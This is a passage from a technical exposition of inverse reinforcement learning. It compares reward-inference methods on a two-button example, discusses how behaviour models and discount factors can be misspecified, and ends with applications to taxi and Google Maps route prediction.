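The method can succeed without finding the reward. For example, the soft-optimal expert who presses "right" with probability 0.711 has feature expectations of (3.10, 6.90) for the features "in A" and "in B". If the list starts with "always left", whose feature expectations are (9.5, 0.5), the best weights are (−0.71, 0.71), and the best policy for them is "always right", at (0.5, 9.5). Once "always right" is added to the list, the expert's feature expectations lie on the line between those of the two listed policies. No weights make the expert better than both, so t is 0 and the algorithm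 stops. The final weights may be zero or equal in A and B, and in either case they don't show which state the expert prefers.

The learner can still match the expert exactly. Before its first press, it picks "always right" with probability 0.711 and "always left" otherwise, then follows that policy throughout. Its feature expectations are (3.10, 6.90), so it scores 6.90 if the true reward is (0, 1) and 3.10 if it is (1, 0), as the expert does.

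Alternatively, the designer can inspect the listed policies and choose one. For every permitted reward, the final list contains a policy that scores no more than ε below the expert. A designer who knows that B is the goal would choose "always right", which scores 9.5 and beats the expert. With k features, the designer needs to inspect at most k + 1 policies, because a mixture of that many can reach any point that a mixture of the full list can.

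Abbeel and Ng prove that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

k/((1 − γ)²ε²) × log(k/((1 − γ)ε)).

The proof shows that each round reduces the distance between the expert's features and the nearest mixture by at least a fixed proportion while that distance exceeds ε. The resulting limit on the number of rounds is very loose. It is about 5,350 for the example, with two features and ε = 0.5, where one new policy was enough. If the true reward isn't a weighted sum of the features, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the largest difference between the two.

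Abbeel and Ng divided their 128 by 128 grid into 64 blocks and gave about a tenth of them a positive reward. Their algorithm came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations. Copying the expert's action in familiar states and acting at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations. Two other baselines, which used one rule for all the cells in a block, never reached that level because such rules couldn't express the expert's policy.

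They also tried the method on a simulated motorway, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The learner used 15 features, which described the car's lane and the distance to the nearest car in that lane. After 30 rounds, they picked a policy by inspection. The table shows the fraction of time the driver and the learner each spent in collision, and two of the weights behind the chosen policy.

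| Style | Driver's collisions | Learner's collisions | Weight on collisions | Weight on the middle lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.077 | 0.008 |
| Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | 0.234 | 0.049 |
| Stay in the middle lane and ignore other cars | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | 0.009 | 0.813 |

The weights mostly make sense. The driver in the last row often hit other cars but wasn't trying to, and the weight on collisions is close to zero. The weights are less reliable on finer preferences. The careful driver preferred the middle lane to the left one, but the two lanes' weights are almost identical (0.0078 and 0.0077). Since nobody specified a true reward, the experiment shows that the learner reproduced the driving styles, not that it recovered what the drivers wanted.

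One could object that a method that may end with a meaningless reward isn't doing IRL. Abbeel and Ng reply that their goal was performance, which is a good answer as long as the learner stays in the same M\R. Another problem is that many policies can share the expert's feature expectations while behaving differently. In the example, the expert moves back and forth between A and B, but a learner following the mixture stays with one button forever.

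### Likelihood and maximum entropy

Ziebart and colleagues' 2008 method removes that ambiguity. Among all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the expert's features, it chooses the one with the highest entropy. Let transitions be deterministic and f_i(τ) be the total of feature i along trajectory τ. The problem is to maximise −Σ_τ P(τ) log P(τ) subject to Σ_τ P(τ)f_i(τ) = μ̂_i for each feature, with the probabilities summing to 1. Attach a multiplier w_i to each feature constraint and η to the last one, then differentiate with respect to P(τ):

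−log P(τ) − 1 + Σ_i w_i f_i(τ) + η = 0

P(τ) is therefore proportional to exp(Σ_i w_i f_i(τ)). This is the expert's trajectory model with λ = 1, and the multipliers w_i are the reward weights.

Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood gives the same answer. Let Z(w) be the sum of exp(Σ_i w_i f_i(τ)) over all trajectories from a given starting state. For N trajectories τ₁, …, τ_N, the log-likelihood is

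L(w) = Σ_j Σ_i w_i f_i(τ_j) − N log Z(w).

Differentiating log Z with respect to w_i brings down a factor of f_i(τ) in each term and divides by Z, which leaves the average of f_i under the model. Call this μ_i(w). Then

∂L/∂w_i = N(μ̂_i − μ_i(w)).

The gradient of L is the expert's feature expectation minus the model's, so it is zero exactly when the two match. The second derivatives of log Z form a covariance matrix, so L is concave and every local maximum is global.

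The 2010 causal model gives the same gradient when transitions are random and rewards are discounted, provided that the press at step t counts with weight γ^t. The log-probability of an action is Q_w(s,a) − V_w(s), so the intermediate values cancel when we average over the expert's behaviour:

E[Σ_t γ^t log π_w(a_t|s_t)] = Σ_i w_i μ_i(π_E) − Σ_s μ(s)V_w(s)

V_w is the best achievable total of reward and entropy. To first order, a small change in w_i affects V_w only by changing the reward that the current policy π_w collects, so the derivative of V_w with respect to w_i, averaged over starting states, is μ_i(π_w). The gradient is again μ_i(π_E) − μ_i(π_w).

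The learner starts with a guess at the weights, solves the soft Bellman equation and computes the feature expectations of the resulting policy. It then raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the model does, lowers the others and repeats until the gradient is close to zero. Parr notes that large state spaces require several approximations. In 2022, *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* called the causal version the most popular formulation of IRL.

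In the running example, suppose R(A) is fixed at 0 and the expert chooses "right" in 8 of 10 presses. The model's log-odds of "right" are 0.9R(B). If p is the model's probability of "right", the log-likelihood is 8 log p + 2 log(1 − p), and its derivative with respect to R(B) is 0.9(8 − 10p). This is zero at p = 0.8, so the log-likelihood is highest when R(B) = log(4)/0.9 ≈ 1.54.

If all 10 presses are "right", the derivative of the log-likelihood is 9(1 − p), which is always positive. The probability of the data rises from 0.11 at R(B) = 1.54 to 0.90 at R(B) = 5 and continues towards 1, so no finite R(B) maximises it. The usual remedy is to penalise large weights. For example, subtracting R(B)²/2 from the log-likelihood gives R(B) ≈ 1.66, which depends on the penalty as much as on the data.

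Parr asks whether it is reasonable to assume that high-reward trajectories are exponentially more likely. If the expert strongly prefers B but its finger slips one time in five, the method still infers 1.54. The fitted policy still matches the expert's feature expectations whatever caused the slips, so Abbeel and Ng's inequality applies, and the policy scores as well as the expert on any reward that is a weighted sum of those features. A wrong noise model therefore does more harm to the interpretation of the weights than to the imitation of the expert.

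Likelihood doesn't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping. It can't distinguish (0, 1.54) from a reward of 1.39 for pressing "right", and the learner returns the first only because its features describe states. The derivation makes the distribution over trajectories non-committal, and these two rewards share that distribution. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2020) instead applies the term to the reward, saying that the method finds a "most non-committal reward function" among the many consistent ones.

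Snoswell and colleagues also replace the entropy with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution is from a reference distribution. This gives the 2008 model for random transitions a more rigorous derivation than its original, heuristic one. If the reference is an agent that presses at random, the result is the trajectory model with transition probabilities, including its tendency to favour risky actions.

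### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian IRL doesn't have to name a single best reward. The learner starts with a prior P(R) over rewards, assumes a Boltzmann-rational expert and updates on the demonstrations:

P(R|D) ∝ P(R) × Π_{(s,a) in D} π_R(a|s)

The posterior usually has no formula, so the learner approximates it with samples. To draw them, it moves at random through the space of rewards, solves the MDP for each proposed reward and tends to keep proposals with a higher posterior probability.

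According to Lazzati and Metelli, Ramachandran and Amir proposed a prior that is uniform between −1 and 1 for every entry of the reward. The table shows the running example's posterior under that prior and under a wider one, with R(A) = 0 and λ = 1.

| Prior range for R(B) | "Right" presses | Posterior mean of R(B) | Probability that the expert prefers B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 8 in 10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
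| −1 to 1 | 10 in 10 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| −10 to 10 | 8 in 10 | 1.77 | 0.98 |
| −10 to 10 | 10 in 10 | 6.4 | above 0.999 |

Ten presses out of ten now give a finite estimate, but the prior largely determines it. Both priors lead to the same direction of preference, but to different sizes.

A learner acting on a posterior over rewards can plan with the mean reward. Under any one reward, a policy's loss is the best possible score minus the policy's own score, and its expected loss is the average of this difference over the posterior. The best possible score doesn't depend on the policy, and a policy's score is linear in the reward. So the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that scores highest on the mean reward.

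The usual objection to Bayesian methods is that the prior is arbitrary. Lazzati and Metelli add that even the uniform prior, which looks neutral, favours some policies over others. This effect is strong in the running example if the reward depends on both state and action, with all four entries uniform between −1 and 1. "Always right" and "always left" are then each optimal with probability 0.34, and switching state on every press with probability 0.29, but staying in whichever state one starts in is optimal with probability only 0.03. Staying is optimal in both states only if its two rewards are nearly equal, since even a small difference adds up over time and makes it worthwhile to move to the better state.

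A defender of Bayesian IRL can reply that a prior makes the learner's assumptions explicit, and that a designer who knows something about the task should use that knowledge. More data also reduces the prior's influence, but only on the choice between rewards that predict different policies. If two rewards predict the same policy, their relative probability stays at its prior value however many demonstrations the learner sees.

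### The whole feasible set and its centre

A learner can also delay choosing a reward and report the whole feasible set. In the example, the feasible state-only rewards are those with R(B) ≥ R(A). Knowing this set is enough for some decisions, because every reward in it makes "always left" optimal once someone swaps the buttons. Kim and colleagues keep the set and use further demonstrations, including suboptimal ones, to shrink it.

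Most applications eventually need a single reward or policy. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) avoids degenerate choices, such as the zero reward, by using a few recordings of a policy known to be worse than the expert's. It picks the feasible reward that maximises the gap between the two policies. If the worse policy presses at random and rewards R(s,a) lie between −1 and 1, the chosen reward in the example is 1 for pressing "right" in B and −1 for everything else.

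Lazzati and Metelli consider a learner that has no such extra data and must act in a new environment. They sort existing methods into three groups. "Best-case" methods use any feasible reward, which may not be the right one. "Worst-case" methods minimise the loss under the least favourable feasible reward. They can be too cautious, they depend on an arbitrary bound on the rewards, and the optimisation is generally hard. "On-average" methods, which include Bayesian IRL, minimise the average loss.

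Their own proposal is an on-average method with a prior that favours no policy. They bound the optimal values and the gaps instead of the rewards. For policies such as staying put, they also widen the bound on values until all deterministic policies are equally likely to be optimal. The policies are equally likely in the environment where the expert acted, but may not be in others. They use the prior only to weight the feasible set and don't claim that experts' rewards follow it.

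The centroid of the bounded set, which is the average of its rewards, then has a simple formula. For an optimal expert, the feasible rewards differ only in their values and gaps. The permitted values are symmetric around zero, so they average to zero. The gap is zero for the expert's action and averages half its upper bound for every other action. After adding a constant and rescaling, the centroid is 1 for the expert's action and 0 for all other actions in the states the expert visits. For a soft-optimal expert, the gaps are known, and the centroid is log π_E(a|s), up to scale. For a Boltzmann-rational expert, it is log(π_E(a|s) / max_a' π_E(a'|s)), where the denominator is the probability of the most likely action in that state.

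None of these formulas contains the transition probabilities, so the learner can estimate the centroid from recordings alone. If a deterministic expert visits 100 states and the rarest appears in 10 per cent of trajectories, 77 trajectories are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95 per cent confidence. Each trajectory must have at least as many steps as there are states. In the original environment, the best policy for the centroid is also optimal for the expert's true reward.

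The centroid can work poorly in a new environment. In the running example, the centroid is the reward of 1 for pressing "right", which fails as badly as behavioural cloning when someone swaps the buttons. The soft-optimal centroid is the reward with v = 0, which did worse than random pressing after the swap.

Lazzati and Metelli's simulations show the same tendency. They used a 10 by 10 grid with four moves and a "stay" action, and reversed the direction of the moves in the new environment. In some runs they also closed off certain cells. The centroid's policy closely resembled one designed to reproduce the expert's visits to each state-action pair, except that it gave all the visited states equal weight. It tended to repeat the expert's actions rather than reach the places the expert had been heading for. The simulations compared policies by their resemblance to the expert's behaviour, so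 they don't test whether the expert would be satisfied with the result.

The centroid method can be defended because it is meant to do well on average over all feasible rewards, and many of those reward the action itself. If the learner may assume that reward depends only on the state, the feasible rewards with both entries between −1 and 1 form a triangle whose centroid is (−1/3, 1/3). A learner that plans with this reward presses "left" after the swap and earns 9.5. In this example, the permitted form of the reward matters more than the rule for choosing among rewards of that form.

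The table compares the criteria. The last column gives the answer for an expert who always presses "right", except where it states another record.

| Criterion | Input | Assumption about the expert | Output | Answer in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | M\R and π_E, or trajectories and a simulator | Optimal | One reward | (−1, 1) for a penalty below 2, zero above it |
| Feature matching | M\R, features and the expert's feature expectations | Its reward is a weighted sum of the features | Policies that match the expert's score | For 71.1 per cent "right": "always right" with probability 0.711, otherwise "always left" |
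| Maximum likelihood or entropy | M\R, features and trajectories | Soft-optimal | One reward and its policy | For 8 in 10: (0, 1.54). For 10 in 10: no finite answer |
| Bayesian IRL | M\R, trajectories and a prior | Boltzmann-rational | A distribution over rewards | For 8 in 10 and a prior from −1 to 1: mean R(B) of 0.55 |
| Whole feasible set | M\R and π_E | Any behaviour model | A set of rewards | Every reward with R(B) ≥ R(A) |
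| Centroid | π_E in the states the expert visits | Optimal, soft-optimal or Boltzmann-rational | One reward | 1 for pressing "right", 0 for "left" |

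## When the expert does not behave as the model assumes

Every criterion for choosing a reward relies on a behaviour model, and people do not follow any of the standard models exactly. They have biases, forget things and act on false beliefs. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that a learner cannot solve this problem by inferring the behaviour model from the demonstrations along with the reward, because behaviour alone cannot separate the two.

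### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann call the behaviour model a planner, p, and it contains all of a person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy π if the planner turns R into π, written p(R) = π. To keep sampling error out of the argument, they let the learner know the environment and the person's whole policy. The argument has four premises:

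1. A planner and a reward together produce behaviour, and the learner observes only the resulting policy.
2. For any reward at all, some planner produces that policy.
3. The simplest compatible pairs include absurd ones.
4. The pair we would accept as a fair description of the person is more complicated than those.

If all four hold, neither more data nor a preference for simple explanations leads the learner to the intended pair.

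Any reward is possible, because the planner could return the observed policy whatever reward it receives. In the running example, this planner describes an expert who presses "right" out of habit. The table compares this planner-reward pair with three others that also produce "always right". The last column shows the outcome when the true reward is (0, 1) and a machine maximises the pair's reward after someone swaps the buttons.

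| Planner | Reward | Expert's presses after the swap | True reward the machine earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises its reward | (0, 1) | "Left" | 9.5 |
| Minimises its reward | (0, −1) | "Left" | 0.5 |
| Always presses "right" | Any | "Right" | Anything from 0.5 to 9.5 |
| Maximises only the current step's reward | 1 for pressing "right" | "Right" | 0.5 |

Observing the expert after the swap distinguishes the habit from the pursuit of B. But a maximiser of R and a minimiser of −R press the same buttons in every environment, so observing the expert in more environments, which worked when the learner knew the behaviour model, can't distinguish them. A slightly more complicated habit, such as pressing "right" with the old wiring and "left" with the new, could also match the pursuit of B both before and after the swap.

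A learner that can't rule out any reward can't guarantee a small loss either. Any policy's losses under R and −R add up to the difference between the best and worst possible scores under R, so one of the two losses is at least half that difference. With state-only rewards between −1 and 1, "always right" loses nothing if the reward is (−1, 1) but 18 if it is (1, −1). Pressing at random loses 9 in both cases, and no policy can guarantee a smaller loss.

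### Why simplicity does not help

When several hypotheses fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. Any compatible pair of planner p and reward R yields the policy π in one short step, by applying p to R. A few more lines of code turn π into the pair "always do π, with zero reward" or the pair "maximise the current step's reward, with 1 for doing what π does". These absurd pairs are therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes little code, so the minimiser of −R is about as simple as the maximiser of R.

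The claim that the intended pair is more complicated is only a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. This effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account of a person would have to state its size for each kind of good. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that even the complete policy doesn't determine which behaviour counts as a mistake, because people from different cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds.

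The argument is still damaging without this conjecture. Even if the intended pair were the simplest of all, its negation would be almost as simple, and a machine that acted on the negated reward would do as much harm as possible. "Max" and "min" are equally short in ordinary programming languages, so there is no reason to expect simplicity to favour the right pair.

Complexity also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that a contrived language could express the intended pair in one symbol, but whoever designed that language would already have to know the answer. They argue that simplicity still fails to identify the intended pair if running time is counted as well as length, or if the complexity of only the planner or only the reward is limited. The habit has the simplest possible reward, and the planner that looks one step ahead is very simple too.

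### What could single out the reward

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that it can't derive from observation. Even a weak one can achieve something. Suppose we assume only that the expert earns more of its own reward than it would by pressing at random. For an expert who always presses "right" and has a state-only reward, this means

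0.5R(A) + 9.5R(B) > 5R(A) + 5R(B),

so R(B) > R(A). The assumption rules out the minimiser and gives the direction of the preference, but not its size. Inferring the size requires a stronger assumption, such as softmax choice with a known temperature, and people are more likely to violate it.

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do so because they already share normative assumptions. If they are right, the problem is solvable in practice, but somebody has to give the learner those assumptions.

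Another reply is to examine the algorithm that produces the expert's actions. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls a bet from Bob, who is betting as if his hand were stronger. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is probably bluffing. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he will win. Her action is the same either way, but the algorithm that produces it is different. We could tell which goal she has by reading the algorithm if we knew which of its variables stood for the chance of winning. With a human expert, we would have to identify the corresponding activity in the brain, so this evidence also needs interpretation.

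A learner could also study the planner on tasks with a known reward. For example, we could pay the expert for each step in B and see whether it presses "right". This would distinguish a maximiser from a minimiser, provided the expert cares about the payment and plans the same way on other tasks. Skalse cites Shah and colleagues (2019), who learned the behaviour model and the reward in separate steps and concluded that the approach has significant practical difficulties.

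Other researchers build known biases into the model by hand. Skalse's examples include models of people who are sensitive to risk and of people who discount hyperbolically, meaning they are especially impatient about short delays. No such model will be exact. In experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021), wrong behaviour models could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors.

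### Harmless and harmful errors in the model

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) examines how accurate the behaviour model needs to be. The expert follows one model, g, while the learner assumes another, f. With unlimited data, the learner settles on some reward R̂ for which f(R̂) = g(R_E), where R_E is the expert's reward. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to g if every such R̂ is within ε of R_E. The definition also requires that f can produce every policy that g produces, and that the learner's error is at most ε when f is correct. They measure error by a STARC distance, scaled so that 0 means the same ranking of policies and 1 means the opposite ranking.

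For the soft-optimal and Boltzmann-rational models, they prove that a departure from the model is harmless exactly when the expert behaves as the model predicts for some reward within ε of its actual reward. A wrong temperature can meet this condition. An expert with λ = 2 behaves like one with λ = 1 and half the reward, so a learner that assumes λ = 1 infers a reward of 0.5 in B instead of 1, but still ranks the policies correctly.

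Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier considered a more lenient standard, which requires only that the inferred reward give the right optimal policies. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rationality meets it whenever the expert gives every action some probability and the best actions the highest. Suppose the expert takes the best action 90 per cent of the time and otherwise presses at random. It then presses "right" with probability 0.95, and the learner infers a reward of 3.27 in B, which is the wrong size but still gives the right optimal policy. However, such an expert makes serious mistakes as often as minor ones, so the learner can't tell which are serious.

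A wrong discount factor is more dangerous. In the example, the soft-optimal expert's log-odds of 0.9 determine only the product of γ and the difference in reward, so a learner that assumes γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9 infers R(B) = 1.8 instead of 1. If the reward may depend only on the state, this error changes only the reward's scale, so the STARC distance is zero. The scale still matters when the reward is weighed against a known penalty. A machine using the inferred reward would accept a penalty of 1.4 to turn a step in A into a step in B, although the change is worth only 1.

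When the reward can also depend on the action, the error can reverse the expert's preferences. Write γ̂ for the discount factor the learner assumes. With λ = 1 and deterministic transitions to s′, the learner can return any reward of the form

log π_E(a|s) + v(s) − γ̂v(s′) = log π_E(a|s) + [v(s) − γv(s′)] + (γ − γ̂)v(s′).

The part in square brackets is potential shaping under the true discount factor, so it does not change any decision. The last term is a spurious bonus for reaching states where v is high. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.89 when the true one is 0.9. Apart from shaping, its reward for "right" exceeds its reward for "left" by 0.9 + 0.01(v(B) − v(A)) on each press. If v(B) − v(A) is −100, the difference is −0.1, and an agent that plans with the inferred reward and the true discount factor always presses "left".

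Skalse and Abate's theorem covers any behaviour model that potential shaping leaves unchanged and any environment where actions affect the next state. If the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5, which is roughly the distance between two unrelated rewards. But the guarantee fails because of extreme cases, as in the example, where some rewards would have to be around 90 or −100 to reverse a preference of size 1. A learner restricted to state-only rewards would infer 1.01 for B, which is almost right.

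Skalse and Abate suggest that such restrictions may avoid some of their negative results, if the true reward satisfies them. But restrictions don't help when a choice involves different delays. Suppose a soft-optimal expert with γ = 0.9 chooses between a reward of 1 after one step and a reward of 1 after two. Its log-odds of choosing the earlier reward are 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09. A learner that knows the earlier reward is 1 but assumes γ = 0.5 solves 0.5 − 0.25x = 0.09 and infers that the later reward is x = 1.64. If both rewards are then available after one step, the learner will choose the one it values at 1.64 on the expert's behalf, although the expert is indifferent between them.

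A similar theorem holds for wrong transition probabilities when the reward can depend on the next state. Suppose "right" always leads to B, but the learner believes that it leads to A 1 per cent of the time. Under this belief, a reward of 1,000 for pressing "right" and reaching A, together with about −10.1 for pressing "right" and reaching B, averages zero. The learner can therefore add both to its reward estimate without changing how well it fits the demonstrations. In reality only the penalty applies, so the estimate greatly undervalues "right".

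Small errors in the observed policy can also be serious. Rewards of (0, 0.01) and (0.01, 0) express opposite preferences, but a soft-optimal expert presses "right" with probability 0.502 under the first and 0.498 under the second. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behaviour model is robust to such perturbations. Requiring large rewards wouldn't help, since (5, 5.01) and (5.01, 5) have the same problem. Here too, the worst case is an expert who is almost indifferent. With a reward of (0, 1), an error of 0.0045 in the probability of "right" changes the estimate of R(B) by only about 0.02.

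Skalse and Abate conclude that IRL is highly sensitive to misspecification and that people should be cautious when using it to find out what someone wants. Their theorems support this conclusion about what IRL can guarantee, but don't show that large errors are typical. They acknowledge in the appendix that a single bad pair of rewards is enough to violate their definition of robustness.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

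If the expert is known to perform badly, the learner can ask for information about how good each demonstration is. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, start from trajectories that someone has ranked from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, looks for a reward under which better trajectories have higher returns. If R(τ) is the total reward along τ, the model's probability that τ_j ranks above τ_i is

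exp R(τ_j) / (exp R(τ_i) + exp R(τ_j)),

and a neural network learns the reward of each state by maximising the probability of the observed rankings. The method needs neither the demonstrator's actions nor the transitions to infer the reward, and any pair of unequally ranked trajectories rules out a reward of zero everywhere.

Suppose the running example has two recordings, A-A-A and A-B-A, and someone ranks the second higher. Without discounting, their returns differ by R(B) − R(A), so T-REX learns a higher reward for B. The best policy for that reward goes to B and stays there, which neither recording shows. If a learner had only the better recording and assumed an optimal expert with a state-only reward, it would conclude that A and B are equally good, because the expert moves to B and then back to A.

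Brown and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots and Atari games. For the robots, they recorded a reinforcement-learning agent at different stages of its training and kept only the worst recordings, such as the worst 9, 12 or 24 for the running robot HalfCheetah. Five networks each learned a reward function from 5,000 pairs of 50-step excerpts, and a new agent then maximised the average of their rewards minus a standard penalty on effort. Across the robots and games, the resulting policies often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration.

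In the robot experiments, the rankings came from the simulator's true reward, which is reliable information that the learner wouldn't have in most applications. Brown and colleagues report that T-REX also works with considerable noise in the rankings, but this tolerance may not extend to systematic errors. If the better recordings also have more of some irrelevant feature, a reward for that feature may explain the ranking just as well. Someone who ranks backwards according to −R also produces the same list as someone who ranks correctly according to R, so the learner still has to assume that the judge puts the better recordings first.

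### Several imperfect experts

Kim and colleagues ask for a number instead of a ranking. Each demonstrator k comes with a declared bound ε_k on how far its policy falls short of the best possible score. Let SubOpt(r, d) be the best score under reward r minus the score of a policy with occupancy measure d. The feasible set is then

{ r : SubOpt(r, d_k) ≤ ε_k for every demonstrator k }.

The entries of r are non-negative and add up to 1, which fixes the scale of the bounds. Kim and colleagues rescale occupancy measures so that they also add up to 1. With a single demonstrator and ε_k = 0, the feasible set is the ordinary one for an optimal expert. The constraints are linear, so a linear programme can search the set.

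The guarantees assume that every declared bound holds for all the rewards the learner is trying to recover. Adding a demonstrator then never removes those rewards, and the set of candidate rewards either shrinks or stays the same. Let Z be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and α the share of the new demonstrator's occupancy that falls outside those pairs. Kim and colleagues prove that the set strictly shrinks if the new demonstrator's bound is below α/Z.

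Even a bad demonstrator can therefore be informative. Suppose an optimal demonstrator always presses "right", so Z = 2, and a new one presses at random, so α = 0.5. The set shrinks if the new bound is below 0.25. On this scale, the reward (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.5), and pressing at random loses 0.225 under it, so a bound of 0.225 is true and shrinks the set. For instance, it rules out a reward of 0.5 for each press of "right", under which pressing at random would lose 0.25.

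Kim and colleagues also bound how much the truly optimal policy, with occupancy measure d\*, can lose under any reward left in the set. One bound applies when some demonstrator is nearly optimal. For a demonstrator with occupancy measure d and bound ε,

SubOpt(r, d\*) = SubOpt(r, d) + r·(d − d\*) ≤ ε + ‖d − d\*‖₁,

where the last term adds up the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. The inequality holds because no entry of r exceeds 1. It also holds for mixtures of demonstrators, so several people with different faults may together come close to the optimal policy.

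The other bound requires good coverage but no nearly optimal demonstrator. For each reward r̃ under which the optimal policy loses more than δ, there must be a demonstrator k and a reward r′ that meet two conditions. Under r′, the optimal policy loses nothing and demonstrator k loses between ε_k − δ and ε_k. The optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k must also be larger under r̃ than under r′. Demonstrator k then loses more than δ + (ε_k − δ) = ε_k under r̃, which violates its bound and removes r̃ from the set. Since every such r̃ is removed, the optimal policy loses at most δ under any remaining reward.

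Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals, where the demonstrators differed in which portals they knew how to use. In one setup, demonstrator k knew the first k portals, so the last demonstrator was optimal. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single portal. The learner received 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator. The table gives the optimal policy's loss under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps, for their method and for a maximum-entropy method.

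| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 demonstrator | Maximum entropy, 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Adding specialists barely helped the maximum-entropy method, because it fits a reward to the pooled behaviour, and most of that behaviour does not use most of the portals. The feasible-set method uses each specialist to rule out rewards. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern with a small language model that learned to call five arithmetic tools from demonstrators who each knew one tool. They measured how often the learned model ranked a correct response above one with at most one error. With the feasible-set method, this rate rose from 0.637 with one demonstrator to 0.752 with five. The maximum-entropy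 method averaged 0.323, which is worse than guessing.

The declared bounds are hard to set, because calculating a demonstrator's loss requires the reward that the learner is trying to find. For example, the soft-optimal expert who presses "right" with probability 0.711 loses 0.13 when the reward is rescaled to (0, 0.5). A declared bound below 0.13 would rule out the true reward, while any state-only reward would remain possible with a bound of 0.32 or more. Even a bound of exactly 0.13 leaves some rewards that mildly prefer A. The coverage guarantee is also demanding, because it requires bounds within δ of a demonstrator's actual loss under the comparison reward.

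In some settings, outside evidence such as a chess player's rating or a driver's record on a task with a known score could supply a bound. Such evidence measures skill at the scored task, so using it for another task assumes that the person is about as competent at both. In the grid experiment, every demonstrator had the same bound, 0.1, regardless of how many portals it knew. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may be unavailable in practice and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while monitoring performance on validation data. But measuring performance requires a standard of success, which already provides information about the reward.

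## Two applications: route choice and language-model training

Researchers have applied IRL to drivers' choice of route since 2008 and, more recently, to the example responses used to train language models. A language model writes text by repeatedly choosing the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The table shows what each part of the IRL definition corresponds to in the two problems. Neither problem needs discounting, because every trip and every response ends.

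| | Route choice | Language-model training |
|---|---|---|
| States | Road segments | The prompt and the response so far |
| Actions | Turns onto the next segment | The next token |
| Transitions | Known and deterministic | Known and deterministic |
| Starting states | Origins of trips | Prompts |
| End | The destination | An end-of-response token or a length limit |
| Expert | Drivers | Writers of the example responses |
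| Demonstration set | GPS records of trips | Pairs of a prompt and a response |
| Reward | Minus the cost of each move | Unknown |

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested their 2008 maximum-entropy method on 12 weeks of GPS recordings from 25 taxi drivers. The road network around Pittsburgh had over 300,000 segments and 900,000 possible moves between them. The researchers divided the recordings into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too circular. The reward was a weighted sum of 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of left turns. All trips shared the same weights, although their destinations differed.

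The learner trained on a fifth of the remaining trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their origins and destinations. On average, its predictions shared 78.8 per cent of their distance with the real routes, compared with 72.4 per cent for always choosing the fastest route. Its predictions matched at least 90 per cent of the distance on 53.0 per cent of trips, compared with 43.1 per cent for the fastest route. A Boltzmann-rational model did nearly as well as the learner, with 77.3 and 50.4 per cent on the two measures, so the choice between the two noisy behaviour models mattered less than learning a reward at all.

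The learned costs included a fixed 1.4 seconds per segment. This constant affects behaviour because some routes have more segments than others, whereas adding a constant to every step of a task that never ends would not.

A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), used the same kind of data to predict a driver's next turn and to infer the destination from the first part of a route. Both uses treat the drivers as one expert with one reward and assume that each trip has a destination, which may not be true of a cab looking for passengers.

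### Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2024) applies IRL to a road network with 200 million states. The training set contained 110 million trips and the test set another 10 million, all from a two-week period. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some of the recorded choices may reflect the app's suggestions.

The main baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. The learned reward started from this baseline and added a neural network, plus a separate adjustment for each of about 360 million moves. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route.

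| Correct routes, per cent | Driving, worldwide | Driving, nine cities | Two-wheelers, nine cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 38.9 | 40.3 | 45.1 |
| Fastest route with penalties | 42.8 | 42.7 | 44.8 |
| Learned reward | 49.6 | 50.3 | 55.6 |

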